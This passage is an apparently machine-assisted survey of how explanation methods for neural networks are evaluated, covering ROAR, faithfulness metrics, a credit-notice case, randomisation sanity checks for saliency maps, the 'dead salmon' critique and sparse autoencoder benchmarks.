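Their remedy, which they call ROAR (remove and retrain), is to let the model get used to the damage. The researcher computes a heatmap for every training and test image, replaces the top-ranked pixels with the average colour, trains a new model from scratch on the altered images and measures its accuracy:

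ROAR score at t% = test accuracy of a model trained and tested on images without their top t% of pixels (lower is better)

On the artificial data, this worked. With the worst possible ranking, accuracy did not fall until the useful inputs began to disappear.

Hooker and colleagues tested 18 attribution methods and variants on three collections of photographs, training five models for each altered dataset. Four popular methods, SmoothGrad and three basic ones, did worse than ranking the pixels at random. Two close relatives of SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random.

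But because ROAR retrains the model, it shows what a new model can learn without the marked parts of the input, whereas deletion alone shows what the original model does without them. Suppose every toxic comment in the training data contains both "idiot" and "shut up", and the original model relies on "idiot". A faithful explanation marks "idiot", the researcher deletes it everywhere, and the new model learns to use "shut up" instead. Accuracy doesn't fall, so the faithful explanation gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They remove different shares of the input, hoping to see accuracy drop suddenly once all the redundant parts are gone. They also argue that when accuracy does drop, the original model very likely used what was removed.

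Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, show that this argument can fail too. Their counterexample has two coin tosses as inputs, and the right answer is always the first toss. If a model relies on the second toss, a faithful explanation marks that one. But when the second toss is removed, a new model can still answer perfectly from the first, so the faithful explanation gets the worst possible ROAR score. An explanation that always marks the first toss, whatever the model does, gets the best possible score. ROAR therefore rewards an explanation for finding what is informative in the data, even if the model doesn't use it.

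A model that ignores the only useful input is artificial, but Song and colleagues found a related problem with real images. They blurred heatmaps without using the model or the image, so the blurring could not add information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. This is probably because blurred heatmaps mark compact areas, and removing a compact area destroys more of an object than removing scattered pixels. They also tested two ways of removing half of each photograph in a collection of birds, neither of which used information about a model. Retrained models reached 28% accuracy when they removed a random rectangle and 71% when they removed pixels at random.

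The shape of the marked regions may explain part of the lead that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad had in the earlier ranking. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread across the image.

Researchers have tried to repair the test. Those who developed a variant called ROAD found that the shape of the removed area can give away the answer, according to *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026). A bird-shaped hole, for example, suggests a bird. ROAD fills the holes with estimated pixels and skips the retraining. Blurring still improved ROAD scores in 78 of Song and colleagues' 81 comparisons. Newer tests, including F-Fidelity and GOAR, also try to deal with unnatural inputs.

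ROAR has another limitation, which matters to anyone affected by a single decision. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) point out in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* that it scores a method across a whole dataset and cannot show whether a particular heatmap is right.

### Planting the answer

With artificial data, researchers can avoid removing anything. They know which parts of the input carry the signal, so they can measure how well an explanation overlaps with it. If M is the set of parts that the explanation marks and T is the set that carries the signal, the usual scores are

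precision = size of the overlap of M and T ÷ size of M

recall = size of the overlap ÷ size of T

intersection over union = size of the overlap ÷ size of M and T combined

The pointing game is simpler still. It counts the share of cases in which the highest-ranked point falls inside T.

Say a researcher generates comments and labels them toxic exactly when they contain "shut up". An explanation that marks "idiot" and "shut" has a precision of 1/2, a recall of 1/2 and an intersection over union of 1/3.

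All of these scores depend on the assumption that the model uses the planted signal, which is not certain (see the first section). If "idiot" often appears next to "shut up" in the generated comments, the model may rely on "idiot" instead, and a faithful explanation would lose points for identifying that word. Baer and colleagues add that overlap scores and removal scores can give conflicting results for the same explanation.

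Tests with known answers still have a clear advantage. According to *XAI-Units* (2025), a set of small tests for attribution methods, metrics that don't use known answers usually give only a rough idea of how a method compares with others. So a method can rank first on these metrics and still be poor.

### Are the metrics unreliable?

Metrics also conflict outside constructed examples. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two yes-or-no faithfulness metrics to explanations that language models wrote for their answers to common-sense questions. On average across four models, the metrics disagreed on 48% of the explanations.

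Such results could mean that the metrics themselves are poor. Tomsett and colleagues tested this with methods that psychologists use to check questionnaires and exams. They used a metric's scores to rank explanation methods on each image, then checked whether the rankings were similar across images, as one would check whether examiners agree. They compared four explanation methods and an edge detector, which traces outlines without using the model, on a small image classifier with 86% accuracy.

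The metrics could be statistically unreliable for individual heatmaps. Details that researchers rarely justify, such as whether to replace a pixel with the average colour or a random one, significantly changed the scores, and a score that depends on such an arbitrary choice is hard to defend. Different metrics also did not seem to measure the same thing. Rankings can be unstable even with a good metric, though, because one method may really be better on some images and worse on others.

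Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, tested such metrics more directly by explaining a decision tree, a model that reaches its output through a series of simple checks, here on single pixels. They used two sets of 52,000 artificial images, one with black backgrounds so that blacked-out pixels would look natural, and one with textured backgrounds. Because anyone can see which pixels the tree checks, they reasoned that their explanations were perfect and should get perfect scores. None of the four metrics they tested gave a perfect score. The best was 30% off, and they concluded that current metrics are not reliable enough for real use.

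That conclusion depends on whether the explanations were perfect. A decision tree shows which pixels it checked, but not how much credit each deserves. The team weighted each pixel by how well checking it had sorted the training data, whereas the metrics measure how the output changes for one image. An explanation with the right pixels but the wrong weights could therefore score lower on a metric that was working as intended.

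*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) proposes to grade metrics by their "diagnosticity":

diagnosticity = probability that the metric prefers explanation u to explanation v, given that u is more faithful than v

This is a sensible definition, but to use it a researcher needs pairs of explanations for which the more faithful one is already known, and that information is again missing.

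*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that a metric can remove different amounts of information depending on which attribution method it is testing, so some methods may lose points for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. The paper adjusts the scores for the expected loss.

### Or is "faithful" incomplete?

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, accept that faithfulness means accuracy about the model, but point out that only a definite claim can be accurate. The word "idiot" on its own is not a definite claim, because a reader could take it to mean that "idiot" is enough for a high score, or that the score would fall without it.

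They analyse eight metrics and find that they differ in the claim they attribute to the explanation, in the altered inputs they compare with the original, and in how they combine the results into one number. The metrics described above that keep the model fixed fall into three groups by the claim they test:

| Claim attributed to the explanation | Metrics |
|---|---|
| These numbers predict how much the output will change | Infidelity |
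| The output depends on these parts | Comprehensiveness, deletion, AOPC |
| These parts are enough for the output | Sufficiency, insertion |

Metrics in the same group differ mainly in what they compare. For example, comprehensiveness measures the drop in the model's output score after one set of words is removed, while AOPC removes larger and larger sets and averages the drops.

Shanklin and colleagues showed that the conflict is real by constructing a model with four inputs and three explanations of a single output. Infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each give a different explanation the best score. Every score was calculated exactly, so better measurement could not remove this conflict, and it could not remove the earlier one over "idiot" and "shut" either. The model is also well behaved, in that adding an input never lowers its output.

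On this view, we should choose a metric based on what people will use the explanation for. Shanklin and colleagues try this out on a case where the law requires an explanation.

### The principal reasons for a refusal

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as amended in 1976, and Regulation B, which implements it, require a US lender that refuses credit to send the applicant an adverse action notice giving the "principal reasons". The regulation's official interpretation requires these reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated that this applies fully to complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, and a 2026 rule changed other parts of the regulation, but lenders must still give accurate reasons.

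So the notice has to be faithful, but the rules leave open how a lender should find the principal reasons. The official interpretation gives two example methods. A lender may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or below the average of applicants at or slightly above the passing score. Changing the comparison group can change which factor ranks first, as the loan example in the first section showed.

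Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed. The procedure groups related inputs into factors that an applicant would understand, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. It then uses a form of SHAP to divide the difference in their scores among the factors. The notice names the factors with the largest shares.

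The Wells Fargo researchers allow several reference profiles, but their example uses a strong one, at the 75th percentile on each input. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a profile close to the pass mark. The notice is supposed to explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving her, partly to show her where she fell short. An applicant who narrowly missed the pass mark learns little from a comparison with a much stronger borrower.

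Deciding what to do is harder when factors interact. In one example, an applicant's short credit history and her use of a large part of her available credit together raise her risk score by 4 points, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors.

| Factor | Share under SHAP | Drop in risk if only this factor is corrected |
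|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High credit use | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

SHAP splits the joint effect equally, so a notice that gives two reasons lists missed payments and recent inquiries, but not credit use. Yet correcting the applicant's credit use would help her more than correcting either of the listed items. If the credit bureau had reported her credit use wrongly, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

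Sufficiency and comprehensiveness split over this case as they did over the toxic comment. If we replace factors with the reference profile's values instead of deleting them, the scores for two possible notices are:

| Notice | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments and recent inquiries | 4 | 5.5 |
| Missed payments and high credit use | 6.5 | 7 |

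The first notice names the pair that accounts for more of the high risk on its own, and the second names the pair that would lower the risk more if corrected.

There is a good argument for the second, because the notice is meant to help people correct errors and improve their applications. Shanklin and colleagues do not make this a rule, because looking at corrections one at a time can also mislead. If a lender adds a single penalty when either or both of two factors are bad, correcting one changes nothing for an applicant who has both, so neither would appear to matter. The regulation requires the actual principal reasons, but it does not specify how to divide an effect that two factors produce together.

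### Telling the two readings apart

Both readings explain part of the evidence. Researchers can tell which applies to a particular conflict by asking whether it would remain if they could compute each metric perfectly, with no noise and no unnatural inputs.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness test different claims, so a conflict between them doesn't make either one unreliable. A high rate of disagreement between two metrics, such as the 48% above, shows that researchers can't use them interchangeably, but not that either is flawed.

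Other failures have nothing to do with the choice of claim, so naming a use would not fix them. Blurring a heatmap without looking at the model does not make it more faithful for any purpose. The fall to 0.5% accuracy on damaged photographs mostly reflected the damage, whatever the researcher meant to measure.

The value that replaces a missing part can be a technical detail, such as the colour of a pixel, or part of the claim, such as the reference profile in a credit notice. Shanklin and colleagues accept that this depends on the setting. Their analysis covers only feature attributions and marked parts of an input, and it leaves out ROAR because retraining changes the model.

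*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) advises researchers to use several different metrics and report where they conflict. This helps find weaknesses, but an average of metrics that test different claims would have no clear meaning. It is better to state the claim first, choose a metric that tests it, and then check that metric for faults such as a preference for blurred maps. Random explanations are a good baseline, as are the randomisation tests described in a later section. Whether higher scores on these metrics help people is a separate question, also covered later.

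The order of these steps matters because the second reading can be abused. If faithfulness depends on the use, a lender or researcher could try several metrics and then describe a use that suits the one with the best score. Shanklin and colleagues want evaluators to publish their choices and reasons, which would let others challenge a poor choice. The safeguard would be stronger if evaluators also had to make these choices before seeing the scores.

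## Can a method produce a convincing explanation of a model that has learned nothing?

Most of the metrics in the previous section alter the input and keep the model fixed. Researchers can also keep the input fixed and replace the model's weights with random numbers. The weights are the numbers a neural network uses to multiply and combine its inputs, and they hold whatever it learned in training. With random weights, the network can only guess. If an explanation stays the same after the weights are replaced, it cannot be describing anything the network learned.

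The loan formula in the first section has weights of 1 for income, 2 for balance and 1 for age. If we change these to 3, −1 and 0, the refused applicant's SHAP contributions go from −10, −6 and −14 to −30, +3 and 0. SHAP responds to the change, as it should. A method that gave every refused applicant the same advice, to get a higher income and more savings, would sound sensible, but its advice would be identical under both formulas.

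### Random weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried this on the heatmap methods popular at the time. They took Inception v3, a network that recognises objects in photographs, and randomised its weights in 17 steps, starting with the layers nearest the output. After each step they redrew the heatmaps and compared them with the originals, by eye and with several measures of similarity. They also tested smaller networks that recognise handwritten digits or items of clothing.

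| Method | How it draws the map | Effect of random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Shows how steeply the output changes with each pixel | Map changes |
| GradCAM | Uses gradients at a late layer to mark broad regions | Map changes |
| SmoothGrad | Averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image | Map changes, but edges remain |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value | Signs change, but the object's outline remains |
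| Integrated gradients | Averages gradients between a blank image and the real one, then multiplies by the difference | Signs change, but the object's outline remains |
| Guided backpropagation | Computes the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network | Map hardly changes |
| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies the GradCAM map by the guided backpropagation map | Map hardly changes |

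Adebayo and colleagues found that only the gradient and GradCAM clearly passed. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, also counts SmoothGrad as passing, though it notes that the method's map of a bird turns into a noisy edge drawing instead of pure noise. Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed on every network. An engineer using either method to look for faults would see much the same crisp bird whether the network was well trained or completely random.

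Four of the same researchers had reported a similar result in an earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), where networks with random weights gave maps that resembled the originals both visually and numerically. Even the plain gradient looked fairly insensitive while they were randomising the middle of the network. The later paper replaced the workshop paper and drew finer distinctions, partly in response to a criticism discussed below.

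### Shuffled labels and edge detectors

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues also ran a test that changed the training data instead of the weights. They shuffled the labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7, and trained networks to get more than 95% of these labels right. A network can only do this by memorising the pictures, and these networks did no better than chance on new ones. They compare the test to assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random. If an explanation is the same for a model trained on random diagnoses as for one trained on correct diagnoses, it doesn't explain how a scan relates to the correct diagnosis.

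The gradient, SmoothGrad and GradCAM maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation changed somewhat, but for a handwritten 0 it still marked most of the digit as evidence. Integrated gradients and gradient × input also kept the shape of the digit, although many signs flipped. Someone who saw only these maps could easily take them for explanations of a working network.

Some of the maps that failed, especially those from guided backpropagation and its variants, closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without any model or training data. An edge detector's outline of a bird still seems to explain why a network answered "bird", because the edges lie where a person would expect the evidence to be.

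Adebayo and colleagues worked out why this can happen in a very simple network. The network slides a filter of 3 × 3 weights across the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at any pixel then depends only on which of the nine filter positions covering that pixel gave a positive result. This pattern is the same throughout a patch of even grey, so the map is flat there and changes only where the pattern does, such as at an edge. This is true for almost any filter, including a random one.

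### Signs and black pixels

The first published objection concerned how the team had compared the maps. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of integrated gradients, answered the workshop paper in a short reply whose title begins *A Note about*. Their argument is easiest to follow with an image of four pixels and a model that only adds up weighted pixels. For such a model, integrated gradients with a black starting image comes down to brightness times weight:

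| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0 | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| Trained weight | 2 | −5 | 1 | 2 |
| Attribution, trained model | 0 | 0 | 8 | 6 |
| Random weight | −3 | 4 | −2 | 3 |
| Attribution, random model | 0 | 0 | −16 | 9 |

If we ignore the signs, both models rank pixel 3 first, then pixel 4, then the two black pixels. If we keep the signs, pixel 3 drops from first to last. The workshop paper had ignored the signs. It had also counted black pixels, which make up nearly 80% of a typical digit image and get zero from this method whatever the weights are.

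Sundararajan and Taly measured how much this mattered using rank correlation, which is 1 when two maps rank the pixels identically and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. The correlation between maps from the trained and random networks had been close to 1. It fell to about 0.4 when they left out the black pixels, and to 0 when they kept the signs. Multiplying one image by two unrelated sets of random numbers gives a similar correlation, 0.42, so the remaining 0.4 doesn't show that the method is insensitive to training.

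Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, confirmed that the multiplication carries the picture into the map. When they left it out of integrated gradients, the structural similarity between the maps roughly halved, and the maps looked random from the third randomised layer on. In a language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, integrated gradients responded strongly to random weights even with the multiplication, because the method adds up many internal numbers for each word and the positive and negative ones cancel out. Test results for a method on images therefore may not hold for text.

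This objection refutes the claim that integrated gradients ignores the weights, but it is less help to someone looking at a heatmap. In the later paper, Adebayo and colleagues reported results with and without signs, and found that the shape of the digit was still visible when they showed positive and negative values in different colours. Sundararajan and Taly agree that people use the picture rather than the numbers, and say that they have not shown the method to be trustworthy.

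### What a random network still responds to

The internal activity of a network with random weights can still carry information about its input. The workshop paper cites an experiment in which a simple classifier used the internal activity of a small untrained network to identify handwritten digits with an error of 2%. The design of an image network makes it respond to edges and local patterns even before training, so a map that shows edges may accurately show what the random network does.

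Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, developed this point for networks that are only partly random. The test randomizes layers starting from the output, so the layers nearest the image stay intact for most of the procedure. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake behind a fisherman, no later layer can, and a faithful map must leave the lake dark both before and after the later layers are randomized. Parts of the image that produce strong activity also tend to stay important after randomization. Binder and colleagues compared two equally large groups of signals, one at least ten times as strong as the other. They proved that with random weights, when the strong group adds to the output, the weak group adds more than it at most about 3% of the time.

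Many modern networks also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. When the team randomised one layer of such a network, its outputs for the 1,000 possible objects still correlated with the original ones. The explanation hardly changed either, which was correct because the network was still doing much the same thing.

These arguments are strongest against drawing conclusions from the intermediate steps, where some layers are still trained. They are weaker once every layer is random, because no trained layers remain to preserve the pattern, yet the explanations from guided backpropagation still hardly changed. Adebayo and colleagues had accepted that an explanation can reflect a network's design alone. They replied that people should then use it only for tasks where knowing the design is enough, which excludes finding out what a network has learned.

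Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task confounded the original experiment. A digit image contains only a digit, so a trained network should respond to the digit and a random one can hardly respond to anything else. Even a perfect method would therefore produce similar maps for both networks.

They therefore built tasks in which a trained network has to ignore something that an untrained one would not. In one, they placed two small photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the right answer. In another, they added a shape to some of the digit images and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation now passed. In the first task, it marked the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for an untrained one. In the second,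 it marked whichever of the digit or the shape the network had learned to name. The plain gradient did equally well.

Yona and Greenfeld support this with example maps instead of similarity scores, but the examples are enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on what the network learned. Guided backpropagation is still not safe to use on ordinary photographs with one large object in the middle, because a user cannot tell a trained network from a random one by looking at the map. Chaszczewicz similarly concludes that a failure is specific to a combination of method, network and task.

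### Noise passes

A method can also pass the test and still be wrong. Suppose a method reversed the sign of every SHAP contribution, so that the refused applicant read that her low income had helped her. Its output would change completely when the model's weights were randomized, as SHAP's does, so it would pass despite being wrong about every applicant.

Binder and colleagues found a version of this problem that affects real methods. The structural similarity index, a common way to compare maps, depends on whether brightness rises and falls in the same places in both. Two unrelated maps of random speckle have close to the lowest possible similarity, so a method that ignored the network and drew new speckle every time would get a nearly perfect score. Gradient maps of deep networks look a lot like noise, which may account for part of their success.

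The team then compared the randomisation test with a form of deletion that blurs the highest-ranked patches of a photograph, and the order of the methods partly reversed. Guided backpropagation and several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did clearly better than the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients. LRP passes the output score back through the network in proportion to each part's contribution. Binder and several co-authors helped invent it, and it does poorly under randomisation, so they had a stake in the result. They concede that blurring has faults too, but their argument about noise does not depend on it.

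They recommend using randomisation only as a yes-or-no check for whether an explanation responds to the weights at all, and never to rank methods that pass. This makes sense because a pass removes only one reason for distrust, and the map may still mark the wrong pixels. A clear failure is a good reason not to use that method to find out what that network has learned about that kind of input.

### Repairing the test

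The test has become standard despite these problems. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists it as a measure of fidelity and describes it as suitable for any kind of explanation that researchers can compare for similarity.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two revisions. One averages each map over 50 slightly altered copies of the image before comparing, so that noise cancels out. The gradient and SmoothGrad then scored worse, as expected from the argument about noise, while guided backpropagation's score barely changed. The gap between the best and worst methods shrank only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

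The other revision drops the comparison between maps. It measures how disordered a map is by its entropy, which is low when most pixels have similar values and high when the values spread evenly over the whole range. The score is the relative rise in entropy when all the weights become random:

score = (entropy with random weights − entropy with trained weights) ÷ entropy with trained weights

A higher score is better. Pure speckle no longer gets the best score, because it is equally disordered before and after. But the score assumes that a random network should produce a disordered map, and the edge-like gradients of the simple network above are a reason to doubt this. Hedström and colleagues tested ten methods on four combinations of network and dataset, and no method was consistently best.

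The original finding also holds for newer networks. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) tested current methods on three image networks, including a vision transformer, a design that has replaced older ones in many uses. It reports that after the transformer was fully randomised, a form of LRP still produced a map with a rank correlation of 0.45 with its original, the highest of all the methods tested. The researchers also compared the calculations behind the maps, which they describe as a distribution of paths leading back from the output to the pixels. These paths changed about as much as they would between two unrelated random networks. The calculation therefore contained information about the weights, which was lost when the method added everything up into one picture. This may help people design better methods, but it doesn't help a user who sees only the picture.

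### The dead salmon

In 2009 Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain whose activity correlated with the emotional content of the photographs. A scan consists of many thousands of small volumes, and the analysis tested each one separately without correcting for the number of tests. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 1,000 tests on pure noise produce about 50 false alarms.

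*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on explaining AI has the same kind of problem, and that it extends far beyond heatmaps. The paper collects reports of plausible results on random networks from several families of methods:

- feature attribution, as in the experiments above
- probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property such as sentiment from a network's internal activity
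- sparse autoencoders, which a later section discusses
- circuit discovery, the search for the part of a network that carries out a task
- causal abstraction, which matches the inside of a network to a simple algorithm

The researchers also ran 300 sentences from film reviews through BERT, a language model, after randomising all its weights. Some of its internal activity correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe could predict whether it was positive better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests would remove the correlations, but the probe would still beat chance. A random network still turns different words into different numbers, so a probe can learn which numbers go with "fantastic" without the network having learned anything about sentiment.

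### Explanations as estimates

The paper's remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, which needs a margin of error and a comparison with stated alternatives. For a dead salmon, the obvious alternative is a random network of the same design. The researcher applies the method to the trained network and to B random ones, scores how well each explanation fits, and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one) ÷ (B + 1)

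A small p means that random networks rarely do as well. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the test can need little computation.

The researchers tried it on three properties that probes can read from language models, with 100 random networks each time. For the sentiment of film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but on no layer did they do significantly better than probes on the random networks. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers gave significantly better results than the random networks. For the latitude and longitude of places, the researchers used a small model, Pythia-160m, and randomised everything except the embeddings, the numbers that stand for each word at the start. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation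 in location. Probes on the final layers of the trained model still did clearly better than those on the random networks, so the test does not reject everything.

A layer that fails this test may still contain the information, because much of what a probe finds about parts of speech is already in the words and is still there after they pass through random layers. The comparison measures what training added, and the result depends on which parts of the model the researcher randomises. The paper therefore recommends that researchers state which parts they randomised.

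The paper also argues that tests on random networks catch only the easier errors. The deeper problem is that several incompatible explanations can fit a trained network equally well. In its example, a network receives an input X, which is 0 or 1, and copies it to two internal parts, A and B. The output is 1 if either part is 1. One researcher switches B off, sees that the output still matches X every time, and concludes that the output comes from A. Another switches A off and concludes that it comes from B. Both explanations fit perfectly and are equally simple, so preferring the simpler one doesn't help.

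Further experiments can rule out some of these explanations. If a researcher forces A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1. The explanation that only B matters predicts 0, so it is wrong. Forcing B to 1 rules out the explanation that only A matters in the same way, which leaves only the explanation that includes both parts. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which experiments will distinguish the explanations, so the paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit instead of just one.

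To make such cases visible, researchers would specify which questions about the network the explanation should answer, what form it may take, and how they measure its errors. The best explanation is then the one with the lowest average error on those questions. Researchers could still pick questions that favour a preferred explanation, just as they can pick a favourable faithfulness metric, and under the paper's proposal they would only have to disclose their choice.

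According to the paper, many of the fixes so far, such as random baselines and limits on how complex a probe may be, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time. For methods that claim to describe a network's internals, this is a fair answer to the objection that better methods would solve these problems without a statistical programme. The paper exempts exploratory work, which looks for hypotheses instead of testing them, and studies of what people understand from an explanation, where a comparison with random networks would be irrelevant.

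## Have explanations of language models been tested any better?

Researchers developed most of the tests in the last two sections for heatmaps. Explanations of today's language models often take other forms: descriptions of features inside the network, reasons the model itself writes, and a second model's written account of the first one's internal activity. In 2025 and 2026, several teams tested these kinds of explanations against known answers and simple baselines. They found some of the methods useful, but also found that popular scores can be high when the explanation is wrong.

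### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

At each layer, a language model represents a word as a list of numbers, often several thousand of them, known as its internal activity. A single number in the list rarely stands for a single idea. A sparse autoencoder tries to rewrite the list as a sum of a few features. Each feature has a fixed direction, which is a list of numbers of the same length, and a strength that depends on the text. One half of the autoencoder, the encoder, chooses the strengths. The other half, the decoder, multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results to rebuild the original list. Training adjusts both halves to lower

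cost = squared error of the rebuilt list + λ × sum of the strengths

where λ sets the penalty for using many features at once.

An autoencoder with three features, whose directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), can rebuild the list (3, 4) exactly in two ways. It can use the first feature at strength 3 and the second at strength 4, or only the third at strength 5. The strengths add up to 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so the penalty on total strength favours the third feature. But the network may have been combining two separate ideas, such as debt and age, that often turn up together. The autoencoder would then report a single feature that the network doesn't use, even though it rebuilt the list without error. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) lists this merging of concepts among the known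 faults of sparse autoencoders, along with the splitting of one concept across several features.

### Descriptions that one model writes and another scores

The features come without names, and a typical autoencoder has between 16,384 and 262,144 of them, according to *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), far too many to inspect by hand. Researchers therefore have one language model describe the features and another score the descriptions. The first model gets passages in which a feature was active. Its description should be "mathematics" if the passages contain "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", and "spelling mistakes" if they contain "freind" and "adress". The second model gets only the description and some new passages, and predicts which of them activate the feature. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* introduced an open-source version of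 this process with five new scoring methods.

The procedure resembles forward simulation, but a language model replaces the volunteer and predicts a feature's activity instead of a model's output. It tests only whether the feature is active where the description says. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, rates correct predictions on unseen passages as moderate evidence for a description. For stronger evidence, it calls for tests on near misses, which are similar passages that don't fit the description. For example, a feature described as "mentions of debt" should be active for "she owes the bank $500" and inactive for "she has $500 in the bank".

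Language models both write and score the descriptions, so the model doing the scoring may miss the same errors as the model that wrote them. A low score is also ambiguous, since either the description or the feature itself may be at fault. Kim and colleagues suggest comparing several independently written descriptions and having experts look at selected cases, though they accept that agreement may only reflect shared biases. Researchers have also misread parts of networks from a few striking examples, as a later section describes.

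Even a perfect score would not show whether the network uses the feature. Almost any direction is active for some passages and not others, and a good enough writer may find a description that fits.

### Known features and random ones

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, created artificial activity from 3,200 features they had chosen themselves, some common and some rare. Each example was a list of 100 numbers that combined about 20 of the features. They trained four leading autoencoder designs on these lists and checked how many of the features each had found. All four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the lists, which researchers would normally consider a fairly good result, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones.

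The fourth design, TopK, recovered 43%. It allows only a fixed number of active features per list, and the team had set that number to the true average of 20. When all the features were equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them, while the other three designs found almost none. So the method can work, but it depends heavily on this setting, and nobody knows the right number for a real language model. In a different artificial test that Lamsiyah and colleagues describe, TopK's recovery fell from 98.4% to 23.4% when the number of allowed features rose from 20 to 50.

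Real models have no known features to compare an autoencoder's features with, so Korznikov and colleagues adapted the random-weights test from the previous section. They trained autoencoders on activity from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, but kept part of each one at or near random values. Some had a fixed random encoder, some had fixed random directions, and some had directions that could move only slightly from their random starting points. If a benchmark measures whether an autoencoder has found meaningful features, these autoencoders should score much worse on it than fully trained ones.

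| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation rebuilt | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Scores for feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Identifying concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact by editing features | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The partly random autoencoders did nearly as well, with a description score of 0.87 against 0.90 for the fully trained ones. A score of 0.90 is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder's features are meaningful. The trained features could still be meaningful, because the partly random autoencoders also learned a lot. Each of their directions had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to a random direction (where 1 means identical), but a direction can do that and still reach a similarity of 0.6 to a real feature.

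### Are the benchmarks any good?

A gap of 0.03 could be noise or a small but real difference. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) measured the noise by scoring the same autoencoder five times with different random choices. On the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, two description scores had to differ by at least 0.016 for the difference to be reliable. If the noise was similar in the other experiment, full training did improve the descriptions, but only slightly.

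Chanin audited six benchmarks and concluded that researchers should stop using two of them. Both switch off features and check which concepts disappear. In one, a classifier learns to identify professions from data in which all the doctors are men, and the benchmark measures how much of the resulting gender bias goes away when the features linked to gender are switched off. With 500 features switched off, scores on both benchmarks fell as the autoencoders were trained, which would mean that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one.

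The most reliable benchmark tests whether a few features are enough to identify a concept. Even this benchmark, which uses 113 datasets where an older version used five, had trouble telling similar autoencoders apart. When Chanin trained four variants three times each, several benchmarks ranked a different variant first each time, so a researcher who ran them once could easily publish an improvement that was only luck. Chanin could not check description scores against known features, because artificial features have no meaning to describe in words.

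Klotz and colleagues developed two scores that reliably distinguish trained from untrained autoencoders, although for image models. None of the other metrics they compared did this reliably. To compute their scores, they start with photographs in which people have labelled attributes, such as a bird's striped belly, and find the group of features that best matches each label. Then they make pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as a striped or plain belly, and check whether the matching features switch on or off as they should. Because the method depends on human labels, it can't be used to evaluate features for concepts nobody has labelled, and discovering such concepts is one of the main reasons to use a sparse autoencoder.

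### Simple methods on practical tasks

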